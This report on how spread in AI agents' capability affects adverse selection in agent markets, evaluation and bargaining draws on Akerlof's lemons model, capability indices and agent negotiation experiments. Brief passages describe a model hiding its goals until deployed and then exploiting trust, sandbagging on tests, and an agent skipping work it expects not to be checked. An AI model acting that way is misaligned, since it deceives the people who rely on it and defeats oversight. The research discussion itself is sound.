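# Capability dispersion among AI agents: effects on adverse selection, governance and oversight

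## What do capability dispersion and capability gap mean, and how are they measured?

Capability dispersion is the spread of ability across the AI agents in one market or system. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools or messages, usually on someone's behalf. Agents can buy from one another, bargain, and delegate work, and people or other models check the results. The study of capability dispersion's effects draws on the economics of markets where buyers cannot judge quality, and on AI safety research about evaluators that are weaker than the systems they check.

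Suppose a small firm asks a planning agent for a market report. The planning agent can write the text, but it needs a cleaned dataset, so it looks in a public registry where operators list agents for hire. It picks one that offers data cleaning at a fair price and sends it the files. The listing shows a name, a price and a description, but not which model the agent uses, and the operator could swap that model overnight.

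A principal is the person, firm or AI system that delegates a task. In this invented case, the firm is the planning agent's principal, and the planning agent is the principal of the agent it hires. The evaluator is the person or model that checks the cleaned data. This vocabulary comes partly from law. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the American common-law definition, under which agency arises when one person agrees that another shall act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. It leaves open whether an AI agent may pass its work to further agents, as the planning agent does here.

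*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the principal-agent relationship from economics to systems where both sides are language models. When the agent has information that the principal could get only by spending resources, and their goals diverge, the result is agency loss, which is the difference between the principal's intended outcome and the actual one.

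The cause of the loss can arise before or after the hire. If the operator describes a cheap, weak model as a strong one, the problem is the agent's type and exists before any work begins. When buyers cannot see type before they deal, worse types can come to dominate the market, as in the textbook case of used cars. Adverse selection here means that outcome, though Rauba and colleagues use the term for the hidden information itself. Moral hazard arises after the hire, as when a capable agent skips half the rows because it expects the planning agent to read only the summary.

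In the textbook account, the agent knows its own type, but in the registry the operator knows it, and the AI model may have no information about how it compares with its rivals. This is enough for adverse selection, as long as someone on the selling side knows the type and sets the price accordingly.

Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a planning agent can't simply observe what the agents it hires are doing. First, a language model works within a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. If five hired agents each fill a window as large as the planner's, the planner can hold at most a fifth of what they have read. Second, the planner can't interpret another model's internal computation, even with access to its parameters. Third, the reasoning an agent shows may be incomplete or constructed afterward. Rauba and colleagues answer the objection that better technology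 could remove these limits by arguing that if monitoring required no resources, there would be little reason to delegate. That seems too strong, since a principal might still delegate for speed or for a skill it lacks. But a principal that lacks the skill may be unable to judge the work even if it sees all of it, and this is a problem of relative ability rather than missing information.

### Level, dispersion and gap

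The level is how capable the agents are on average, the dispersion is how much they differ from one another, and the capability gap is how much more or less capable one agent is than its counterpart or evaluator. These three quantities are easy to confuse. Each group below has five agents, and the figures are the percentage of tasks that each agent completes. The evaluator completes 80% of the same tasks.

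| Group | Success rates (%) | Mean | Standard deviation | Top ÷ bottom | Largest lead over the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 78, 79, 80, 81, 82 | 80 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 2 points |
| Wide | 62, 72, 80, 88, 98 | 80 | 12.5 | 1.58 | 18 points |
| Narrow, after an upgrade | 88, 89, 90, 91, 92 | 90 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 12 points |

The narrow and wide groups have the same level of capability but different dispersion. The upgrade raises the level by ten points without changing dispersion, but it creates a gap of up to 12 points because the evaluator stays the same. An experiment that pairs stronger agents with a fixed evaluator therefore tests the effect of the gap, and it can test the effect of dispersion only if the researchers also vary the spread of capability among the agents.

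Nor is dispersion harmful in itself. If a principal draws one agent at random for one task, it succeeds 80% of the time in either group. If the job is a chain of five steps, one for each agent, and every step has to succeed, the narrow group finishes 33% of jobs and the wide group 31%. Give the whole chain to a single agent drawn at random, and the wide group does better, 41% against 33%, because its best agent almost never drops a step. (These figures treat the steps as independent.)

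The effect of dispersion depends on whether the principal can see the differences between agents. With honest labels, the principal picks the best agent and gets 98% from the wide group and 82% from the narrow one. Without labels, it gets 80% from either group, so hiding the labels lowers the result by 18 points where dispersion is wide and 2 where it is narrow. Adverse selection requires dispersion that the principal can't see.

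### Capability and alignment

An agent's type includes at least its capability, which is what it can do, and its alignment, which is whether it pursues what its principal wants. A principal may be unable to see either. Rauba and colleagues are mostly concerned with alignment. Their main example of adverse selection is a model that manages people's beliefs about its goals until it has won trust and deployment, then exploits them. They admit that the analogy is loose in one respect, since nobody signs a contract with a language model, and suggest treating public release as the moment of contracting. A registry mostly avoids this problem because the principal hires the agent at a definite time.

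An agent can also deliberately underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. An agent that completes 62% of test tasks may be weak and doing its best, or strong and holding back, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. For the same reason, a high score is no evidence of good intent. Any claim about "good agents" leaving a market therefore has to specify whether "good" means capable or aligned. In this report it means capable unless stated otherwise.

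### What makes one agent better than another

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who gets to use agents and with what effect, distinguishes the availability of agents (whether someone can use one at all) from their quality and quantity. It divides quality into five components.

Core intelligence covers knowledge, reasoning and planning, and depends largely on the underlying model. Speed depends on the computing power behind the agent. Reliability is consistency across tasks. Tool use is the ability to use outside systems such as databases and live data feeds. Disposition is the agent's behavioural tendency, and its value depends on the job. Aggression, for example, may help in a negotiation but do damage in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect core intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality, though no measurements yet support this.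 They reason that core intelligence determines which hard tasks an agent can perform, while tool use determines whether it can act or only advise.

These components can vary independently. Falling prices can spread core intelligence widely while a handful of companies still control access to the important databases. Two agents in the registry could run the same model and still differ greatly in capability, because one has a licensed data feed and well-built instructions and the other has neither. The planning agent could therefore infer only part of an agent's capability from the name of its model.

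Disposition is hard to treat as part of capability. It affects performance, so Sharp and colleagues have reason to count it as quality, but nobody can rank dispositions from worse to better without specifying the task, and some dispositions are closer to alignment. Holding disposition fixed gives a cleaner measure of capability.

Quantity, the number of agents a user runs, is a property of the user more than of the agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances. Many copies can make up for lower quality because they can search in parallel, though Sharp and colleagues cite evidence that returns may fall sharply when the agents are very similar. Copying also affects dispersion. If ninety of the hundred listings in a registry run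 the same model, the registry has far less spread in core intelligence than its length suggests.

### Measures

The natural first measure of dispersion is the standard deviation of task success, which shows how far agents' success rates typically lie from their mean when all are tested on the same tasks. Chance inflates this measure. Five identical agents with a true success rate of 80%, each tested on 50 separate tasks, would show a standard deviation of nearly 6 points by chance alone, about four times the real spread in the narrow group above. Evaluators can correct for this by subtracting the variance that chance would produce, or reduce it by running many more tasks. At 80% success, reducing the chance component to 1.4 points takes roughly 800 tasks per agent.

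The ratio of top to bottom is easier to understand but also easier to misuse, because it depends on whether one compares successes or failures. In the wide group, the best agent succeeds 98% of the time and the worst 62%, a ratio of 1.58. Their failure rates are 2% and 38%, a ratio of 19. The failure ratio is the relevant one for a principal that bears a loss from every mistake. A study that reports a ratio should also give the underlying rates.

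For agents that compete directly, in a negotiation or a game, the usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each agent has a rating $R$, and the expected score of agent A against agent B is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Leaving draws aside, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Behind these figures is a simple rule: every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Only differences enter the formula. Add 300 points to every rating and no prediction changes, so Elo can express gaps and dispersion but has nothing to offer on level. A field of uniformly poor negotiators and a field of uniformly excellent ones can have the same ratings.

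Elo also assumes that ability can be measured on a single scale. Suppose agent A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each three times in four. If they all play each other equally often, they end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest in every pairing, even though one agent in each pairing wins 75% of the time.

Any single score can also hide differences between agents when their skills are uneven. Suppose one agent completes 95% of coding tasks and 65% of negotiations, and another has those figures reversed. Both average 80%, so the measured dispersion is zero, yet they differ by 30 points on each kind of task. For a principal with a specific task, or an evaluator checking specific work, the relevant gap is the one on that kind of task.

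### How far apart current models are

The broadest current figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI, its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks from a pool of over three dozen. The scale is anchored at 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Unlike a difference in Elo ratings, a difference in ECI does not convert into a chance of winning. Ratios of ECI scores are also meaningless, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

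In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, models released during 2026 score from 142.4 (Gemma 4 31B, a small model from Google DeepMind) to 162.5 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5). The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so this 20-point range equals about 17 months of frontier progress. For most recent models, the 90% interval extends two to three points either side of the score, so the overall range is reliable but small differences in rank are uncertain.

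In the same table, the mean capability of new models rose by 12 points in a year, while dispersion hardly changed. The ten models that Epoch dates to July and August 2025 have a mean of 143.0 and a standard deviation of 3.8. The seventeen from the same two months of 2026 have a mean of 155.1 and a standard deviation of 4.0. These figures leave out older models still in service and aren't weighted by how many people use each model.

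Much of this spread can occur within a single brand name. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro an ECI score of 161.7, GPT-5.5 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant 143.6. If a registry listing said only "GPT-5.5", a buyer would not know which of these models was on offer, and their scores differ by up to 18 points, nearly the whole range of the year's releases. More of the spread comes from settings, which ECI scores don't always separate. Epoch AI's May 2026 model table lists Claude Opus 4.6 with settings from no extended reasoning to the maximum, but assigns all of these versions the same score.

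The spread can also be expressed as the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, behind closed models, which only their developers can run. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points, in October 2025. Its update of 29 May 2026 gives four months and 8 points for the period since January. The intervals around these estimates are wide, so this is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The two units do not match very well, probably because the frontier moves in jumps. At the trend rate, 8 points would take about seven months, so it is safer to quote the lag in both months and points.

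The lag varies more by skill than it has over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that open models are about seven months behind in reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs (September 2026) and six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities (October 2026). The lag also varies between cyber tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks but only like the older Opus 4.5 on long ones. The two Claude models are five points apart on Epoch's general index.

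## When does hidden variation in capability drive the better agents out of a market?

Hidden differences between agents can change which agents are on offer, as well as cause an occasional bad purchase. The standard account of how this happens is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car).

Someone buying a new car knows only the odds that it is good, but knows far more after driving it for some months. Buyers of used cars can't tell a good one from a lemon, so both sell at the same price. That price has to be lower than the price of a new car, because otherwise every owner of a lemon would sell it and buy a new car, which has better odds of being good. The owner of a good used car therefore can't get even the value of an average new car, and may be better off keeping it. As good cars stay off the market, most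 of the used cars for sale are lemons.

With many grades of car, the process can repeat. The best cars leave the market, average quality falls, buyers lower their offers, and the next-best cars leave too. In Akerlof's numerical example, quality is uniformly distributed from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at any price $p$, the cars on offer are those with quality between 0 and $p$. Their average quality is $p/2$, which is worth only $0.75p$ to buyers. No cars are sold, and the traders forgo an average gain of half a unit per car.

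Akerlof offered figures from medical insurance, where customers know more about their risk than insurers do. In a 1956 American survey, hospital insurance covered 63% of people aged 45 to 54 but only 31% of those over 65. This fits the argument but is weak support for it, because retirement alone could explain much of the drop. As Akerlof notes, the most common form of medical insurance was group cover, for which people generally had to be well enough to work.

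*Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Akerlof's Nobel prize, says only that sellers of low-quality cars may crowd out everyone else. Whether they do depends largely on how much quality varies.

### How much dispersion a market can absorb

Akerlof kept the spread of quality fixed in his example, but it is easy to vary. Suppose the quality $q$ of the agents in a registry is spread evenly from $m-d$ to $m+d$, so $m$ is the mean and $d$ is half the range. An agent's operator accepts any price of at least $q$, because the agent either costs that much to run or could earn that much elsewhere. Buyers value the agent at $bq$, where $b$ is between 1 and 2. They can't see $q$, and they compete with one another, so the price rises to the value they place on the average agent on offer.

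If every operator stays, the average quality is $m$ and the price is $bm$. The operator of the best agent accepts this only if $bm$ is at least $m+d$. So everyone trades if and only if

$$d \le (b-1)m.$$

If $d$ is larger, the operators of the best agents withdraw. At a price $p$, the agents still on offer have qualities from $m-d$ to $p$, with an average of $(m-d+p)/2$. Setting $p$ equal to $b$ times this average and solving gives

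$$p = \frac{b(m-d)}{2-b}.$$

Akerlof's numbers ($m = d = 1$, $b = 1.5$) give a price of zero, as expected. In a less extreme case, with $m = 0.7$ and $b = 1.2$, the threshold is $d = 0.14$.

| $d$ | Range of quality | Price | Agents that trade | Average quality traded | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.84 | 100% | 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.625 | 56% |
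| 0.3 | 0.4 to 1.0 | 0.60 | 33% | 0.50 | 24% |

The mean quality of the agents that exist is 0.7 in every row. At $d = 0.2$, buyers start by offering 0.84, and operators whose agents are above 0.84 in quality withdraw. The remaining agents average 0.67 and are worth about 0.80 to buyers, so the offer drops and more operators withdraw. Each drop is smaller than the last, and the price settles at 0.75.

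Beyond the threshold, the price depends only on $b$ and on $m-d$, the quality of the worst agent. With $b = 1.2$, the price is always 1.5 times that quality. If the range at $d = 0.3$ stretched upward from 1.0 to 1.4, the price would still be 0.60 and the added agents would stay out of the market. The price falls when weaker agents enter at the bottom of the range. A general rise in capability has the opposite effect, because the threshold grows with the mean. If the quality of every agent in the middle row rose by 0.3, all of them would trade again.

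The effect doesn't depend on the even spread, which keeps the algebra short. In the wide group of five agents from the first section, success rates run from 62 to 98%, with an average of 80%. If each operator's lowest acceptable price equals its agent's success rate, and buyers will pay 1.2 times the average rate, the price is 96. The best agent's operator needs 98, so that agent leaves. The average then falls to 75.5% and the price to 90.6, which is still enough to keep the other four. In the narrow group, all five stay.

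Akerlof also assumed that buyers don't mind risk. Cautious buyers would pay less in a market with widely varying quality even if no seller left. Showing adverse selection therefore requires evidence that the better agents are the ones leaving, not just that the price falls as dispersion grows.

### The argument applied to agent registries

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that open networks of agents have the structure Akerlof described. It focuses on two standards, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets a server offer tools to a model. A2A, introduced in 2025, lets an agent publish a card listing its skills so that other agents can call it.

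An MCP listing gives a tool's name, description, and input and output formats. Neither standard has a field for how often the result is correct, which inputs lower the accuracy, what evidence supports the claim, or when someone should check it again. Mittal explains that the designers wanted to tell callers how to invoke a skill, which the standards do well. But a skill is either listed or not, so a reliable agent and a poor one can publish identical entries.

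Mittal distinguishes seven types of failure. A caller can observe a crash or a timeout directly, and a refusal or a partial result if the agent reports it honestly. It is harder to notice drift, where an operator changes the underlying model without updating the listing, or misrouting, where the advertised skill doesn't match what the caller needs. Mittal's argument centres on the "confident-wrong" answer, which is fluent, correctly formatted and false, with no sign of doubt. In his example, a planning agent hires another agent to summarise the clauses of a contract that make one party cover the other's losses. The hired agent runs on a small, cheap model that writes good legal prose but confuses the two parties, so the planner receives a tidy but wrong summary and no error message.

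Engineers usually guard against faulty components by running several and taking a vote. If three agents are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, a majority is right about 94% of the time. Mittal points out that agents with similar training data tend to fail on the same inputs, and if they always fail together, the vote is right only 85% of the time.

Errors also build up when agents delegate to one another. Suppose the planner asks one agent to extract the obligations from a contract, that agent hires a second to summarise clauses, and the second hires a third to resolve cross-references. If each is right 85% of the time, errors are independent, and the final answer needs all three to be right, the chain succeeds with probability

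$$0.85 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.61.$$

If failures are not independent, the chain's success rate can be anywhere from 55%, if the three never fail on the same job, to 85%, if they always fail together. Shared weaknesses therefore make a chain more reliable, even though they make a vote less reliable. A check after each step that catches and corrects half of the errors also helps, raising each step's accuracy to 92.5% and the chain's to 79%.

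The 61% figure, often the most striking part of the argument, has little to do with dispersion, because three identical agents would give the same result. It does show why a fall in average quality would be damaging in long chains. If each step succeeds 55% of the time, a chain of five steps succeeds about 5% of the time.

Mittal's paper presents an argument and a simulation, but no new measurements. In the simulation, providers are either reliable (right 92% of the time) or unreliable (55%), and can pay to become reliable. Half pay at the start, but within a few rounds almost none do. Mittal chose these parameters by hand and queried no language model, and he states that the simulation has no empirical weight. It shows that the collapse follows from his assumptions.

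Those assumptions lead to two kinds of decline. In one, which the simulation follows, callers cannot see whether a provider has paid for reliability, so the price is the same either way and every provider saves the money. This happens however small the cost is, even if all agents start out equally capable. All agents end up equally unreliable, so someone who tracked only the spread of capability would see any initial spread shrink while the market got worse. The collapse requires that providers profit from reliability only through reputation among these callers. A developer that has already built a reliable agent for other customers, who test what they buy, cannot save that money when it lists the agent in a registry.

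The other kind of decline is Akerlof's, in which good agents leave. In Mittal's result, reliable providers stay if the price for an average agent is at least what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose callers pay 1.2 times the average reliability and a reliable provider could earn 0.92 elsewhere. With the simulation's success rates, reliable providers then stay as long as they make up at least 59% of the market. The paper also claims that the bad outcome is the only stable one in a market without verification, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

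Confident wrong answers also don't fit the lemons model. Mittal describes them as honest reports of mistaken beliefs, but in the formal model each provider knows its own type. If an agent overrates itself and its operator doesn't know, nobody on the selling side has an informed reason to withdraw. Adverse selection also requires buyers to have learned, at least on average, what they are getting. As long as callers don't discover the errors, they will keep paying too much, which keeps good agents in the market.

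### What buyers can already see

The $d$ in the threshold is the spread in quality that remains after buyers have used everything they can observe. In the widest case in the table, quality runs from 0.4 to 1.0 and a third of the agents trade. If a credible label tells buyers only whether an agent is in the upper or lower half, more agents trade. In the upper half, from 0.7 to 1.0, buyers pay 1.02 based on average quality, and all the agents trade. In the lower half, from 0.4 to 0.7, the price is 0.60 and two thirds trade. The label therefore raises the share of agents that trade from 33% to 83%, although the agents vary as much as before.

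The two halves have equal spreads, but only the lower half loses agents, because its spread is larger relative to its mean. A registry's market could therefore work well for its strongest models and badly for cheap models whose quality is hard to guess.

Model names are already a label of this kind, though an imprecise one when one name covers several versions. Measures of the spread of capability across all models overstate the hidden variation when buyers can see and trust the exact version. They also leave out variation that comes from an agent's tools and data. Akerlof listed guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that arise to reduce the problem.

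### Whether better agents have a better alternative

Owners of good cars withdraw from Akerlof's market because they can keep driving them, and a good car is worth more to its owner than a bad one. It isn't obvious that anything similar holds for software. Unlike a car seller, an operator can serve one customer and still run another copy of the agent for the next.

In *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) expect adverse selection to affect AI agents strongly, especially new ones with little public record. They list three consequences: slower uptake, lower willingness to pay, and fewer chances to learn from real work. They don't list the departure of the best agents, and their basic model gives no obvious reason for it, because every agent gets the same payoff of zero from staying out of the market.

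The threshold can take this into account. Suppose that when quality rises by one unit, the lowest price an operator will accept rises by only $s$ units, while the average operator still wants $m$. Everyone then trades if

$$d \le \frac{(b-1)m}{s}.$$

With $m = 0.7$ and $b = 1.2$ as before, the threshold is 0.14 when $s = 1$, 0.28 when $s = 0.5$ and 0.56 when $s = 0.25$. When $s = 0$ there is no threshold. Buyers pay 0.84 and every operator will accept 0.70, so all of them stay however much their agents differ. The spread in the prices that operators will accept drives agents out, and a wide spread in capability matters only to the extent that it produces a wide spread in those prices.

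Two things could make $s$ large for AI agents. The first is a shortage of computing power. Zhang and colleagues treat computing cost as the main limit on copying an agent, and note that real shortages make additional capacity increasingly expensive. When capacity is scarce, serving one customer means turning away another. If some of those others can recognise a good agent and pay for it, perhaps because they have dealt with its operator for years, then the better agent has a better alternative.

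The other is the cost of the model. Many operators use models they don't own and pay the developer's posted price for each call. If the stronger model costs more, an operator using it must charge more to break even. When the going rate is too low for that, the operator can switch to the cheaper model and keep its listing instead of leaving the registry. For the buyer, this is much like a good agent leaving, except that the number of listings doesn't change.

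The lemons model has one price for all agents that look alike, but operators in a registry can each set their own. If operators of good agents charge more, buyers might be able to use price to tell good agents from weak ones, but only if operators of weak agents would lose by charging the same.

Cost can even fall as quality rises, for instance if a capable agent finishes a job in one attempt and a weak one needs five. Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, study the reverse market, where the buyer may know more than the seller who sets the price. They call selection adverse when the seller's cost rises with the good's value to the buyer, and favourable when it falls. The same distinction applies here. Suppose quality again runs from 0.4 to 1.0, but cost per job falls evenly from 1.0 for the worst agent to 0.4 for the best. The price settles at 0.90, the worst sixth of agents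 leave, and average quality rises from 0.70 to 0.75. The dispersion in quality is the same as in the earlier case, where the best two thirds of agents left.

### When more private information does not reduce trade

In the model with evenly spread quality, the market works less well the more sellers know that buyers don't. If operators knew nothing about their own agents, each would accept a price of 0.7, the mean, buyers would pay 0.84, and every agent would trade. As operators learn more, their estimates spread out, and the spread of those estimates has to stay below the threshold.

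Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, showed that giving sellers better information doesn't always reduce trade. It makes buyers more suspicious of whatever is on offer, which lowers demand, but it can also change what sellers are willing to supply. Trade rises or falls depending on which effect is larger.

Trade can rise when operators learn how capable their agents are, even if the better agents stay off the market. In an invented example, half of the agents are worth 0.4 to their operators and 0.5 to buyers. The other half are worth 1.0 to their operators, who have a special use for them, and 0.8 to buyers. If operators can't tell which kind they have, each wants at least the average value of 0.70, but buyers will pay at most their own average of 0.65, so nobody trades. Once operators can tell, they sell the weaker agents at a price between 0.4 and 0.5, and half the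 agents trade. They keep the better agents because those are worth more to them than to buyers.

Low average quality among the agents on offer does not prove that the market is inefficient. Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver (2018), in *Adverse Selection, Efficiency and the Structure of Information*, distinguish adverse selection from inefficiency in a labour market model where a worker's value depends partly on fit with a particular firm, and firms should keep only the workers who fit. In a related model, Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver (2020), in *Training, Recruitment, and Outplacement as Endogenous Adverse Selection*, found considerable adverse selection with no loss of efficiency. In that model, rival employers learn a lot about workers who fit their current firm badly and little about those who fit well. An operator that keeps its best agents for its own business and rents out the rest could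 be in a similar position. Showing harm would require evidence that buyers valued the withheld agents more than their operators did.

Kartik and Zhong model a market in which trade always benefits the two sides jointly, and they vary what each side knows while holding values and costs fixed. They show that any division of the gains is possible under some arrangement of information, provided each side gets at least what it could guarantee itself. In one such arrangement, trade always happens and the buyer gets the entire gain, even though the seller sets the price. To predict how much trade will happen in an agent market, one therefore needs to know what each side knows as well as how widely the agents' capability varies.

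Giving buyers better information is the safer change. Levin found that it always improves trade, as long as demand falls when the price rises. But it can fail to do so when buyers learn separately and a seller can go from one to the next. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) analyses a market in which each buyer has a private signal about the quality of an asset. The more buyers there are, the more likely it is that others have already turned the seller down, so receiving an offer is a bad sign. Similarly, in a registry where every buyer runs its own tests and publishes nothing, a planning agent that found a promising agent idle would have to consider that others may have tested and rejected it.

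## What happens when agents of unequal capability bargain, and do their users notice?

Buyers in Akerlof's model know the average quality of the goods on sale. Whether people could learn the average quality of AI agents depends on what they can tell from the agents' results. Researchers have studied this by having agents of different capability bargain with one another.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack without consulting the people they represented.

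Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to exchange the goods. Participants learned which market was real, and that the models differed, only after they had filled in a survey.

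### What a stronger agent gains

In the mixed markets, the same person closed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand experiments. The 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, also sold for $3.64 more on average through Opus. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

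In a broader analysis of all four markets, which adjusts for the item and the other side's model, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per deal and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. People in the real market took part in 5.4 deals on average, so a weaker agent would cost the average person around $14. Anthropic warns that the price effects may be overstated, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

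These estimates imply that if everyone switched from Haiku to Opus, the seller's gain and the buyer's saving would almost cancel out, and the average price would rise by only 23 cents. Each person has a reason to upgrade, but on price alone the group gains nothing.

Wider gaps in capability can cost much more. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 products drawn from electronic devices, vehicles and real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent knew the budget. Every model played both roles against every other model and against itself. OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 did worst.

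To estimate losses, Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong agent. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and two small models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing. The last column below is calculated from the average payments they report.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Change in average payment |
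|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | (baseline) |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

The drop in payments is lost revenue for the seller, not lost profit as Zhu and colleagues describe it, and profit falls by a larger percentage. If costs are 80% of the baseline price, a 14.1% drop in revenue removes about 70% of the profit. The average payment in the baseline is over $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect real estate and are a poor guide to the loss on a phone.

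Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers, probably because the price had more room to fall than to rise. Two strong agents settled only 6% below the retail price, so a buyer who got no discount would have paid about 6.5% more than the price those agents reached. A strong buyer could push a weak seller much further, to wholesale cost or even below it. In Project Deal, where people traded used goods with no standard retail price, a better model helped buyers and sellers about equally.

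### Which losses users can see

Participants in Project Deal rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale, where 1 and 7 meant unfair to one side or the other and 4 was the midpoint. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. People were slightly more satisfied with the deals Opus made for them, but chance could explain the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus market's results higher and 11 the Haiku market's.

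Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage. The rankings are weak evidence for this because the sample is so small. A standard test could have ruled out chance only if at least 20 of the 28 people had favoured Opus. In this sample, 61% preferred what Opus got them. If the same share of all users did, an experiment of this size would fail to establish that preference about five times in six.

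Some participants may also have had good reasons to prefer the Haiku results. They were ranking each market's results as a whole, and a person who gets the one thing they wanted may not mind losing $14 on the rest. But participants could compare their results across all four markets, while an ordinary customer who sells a bike for $38 has no way of knowing that another agent would have got $65.

Prices also vary too much for a few deals to be informative. Anthropic's figures for the 44 matched items imply that the difference between the two models' prices had a standard deviation of about $9, against an average of $3.64. The average difference would reach twice its standard error after about 25 matched pairs of sales. A company that makes thousands of similar deals could therefore detect the difference, but a person with five deals could not.

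Other losses are easy to spot because the user can check them against a fixed figure. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. Some agents paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it. Typically, the seller's agent asked for the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions not to, and the seller's agent raised the price to match. Agents that bargain well don't always stay within budget most reliably. The best negotiator, o3, overspent in 2.7% of cases, while GPT-4o-mini had the lowest rate, at 0.4%.

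A larger experiment found a sharp threshold for this kind of error. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, grouped into three tiers of capability. One agent represented a buyer with private information about demand for a product, the other represented a seller without it, and they had to agree on a quantity and a payment. Models in the lowest tier accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and 0.0% in the top tier.

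The prompts contained the profit formulas, so the weak agents could have recognised a bad contract. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using models below the threshold have software verify the profit. This check doesn't require knowing what a better agent would have achieved. But it would not have helped the Haiku users, because most of their losses were probably a few dollars on deals that looked acceptable. Obvious losses should become rare as the weakest models fall out of use, but the losses that users can't see may remain.

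### The model and the instructions

Project Deal offers little evidence that users can make up for a weaker model by giving it better instructions. Some participants asked their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the selling price or the buying price. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had set asking prices about $26 higher. Anthropic assigned the models at random, while participants chose their own instructions, so the effect of the instructions is hard to compare with the effect of the model.

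Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

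*Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that, with 201 participants, telling an agent to be ruthless instead of cooperative improved its score by 0.02 points, while using Opus instead of Haiku improved it by 0.12. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) reports the same six-to-one ratio, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, cooperative agents sometimes accepted a book their user wanted less so that everyone would get one.

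These scores are based on Claude's own ranking of the books for each person, which was only a rough guide to people's tastes. Participants also ranked ten books themselves. For any two of these, the agent and its user agreed on which was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the books that agents traded were typical, 39 of every 100 swaps that an agent counted as an improvement would have left its user with a book they liked less. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to what the agents didn't know about the participants rather than to how they traded. This may also be why a better negotiator is hard to notice, since it uses some of its extra skill to pursue the wrong book.

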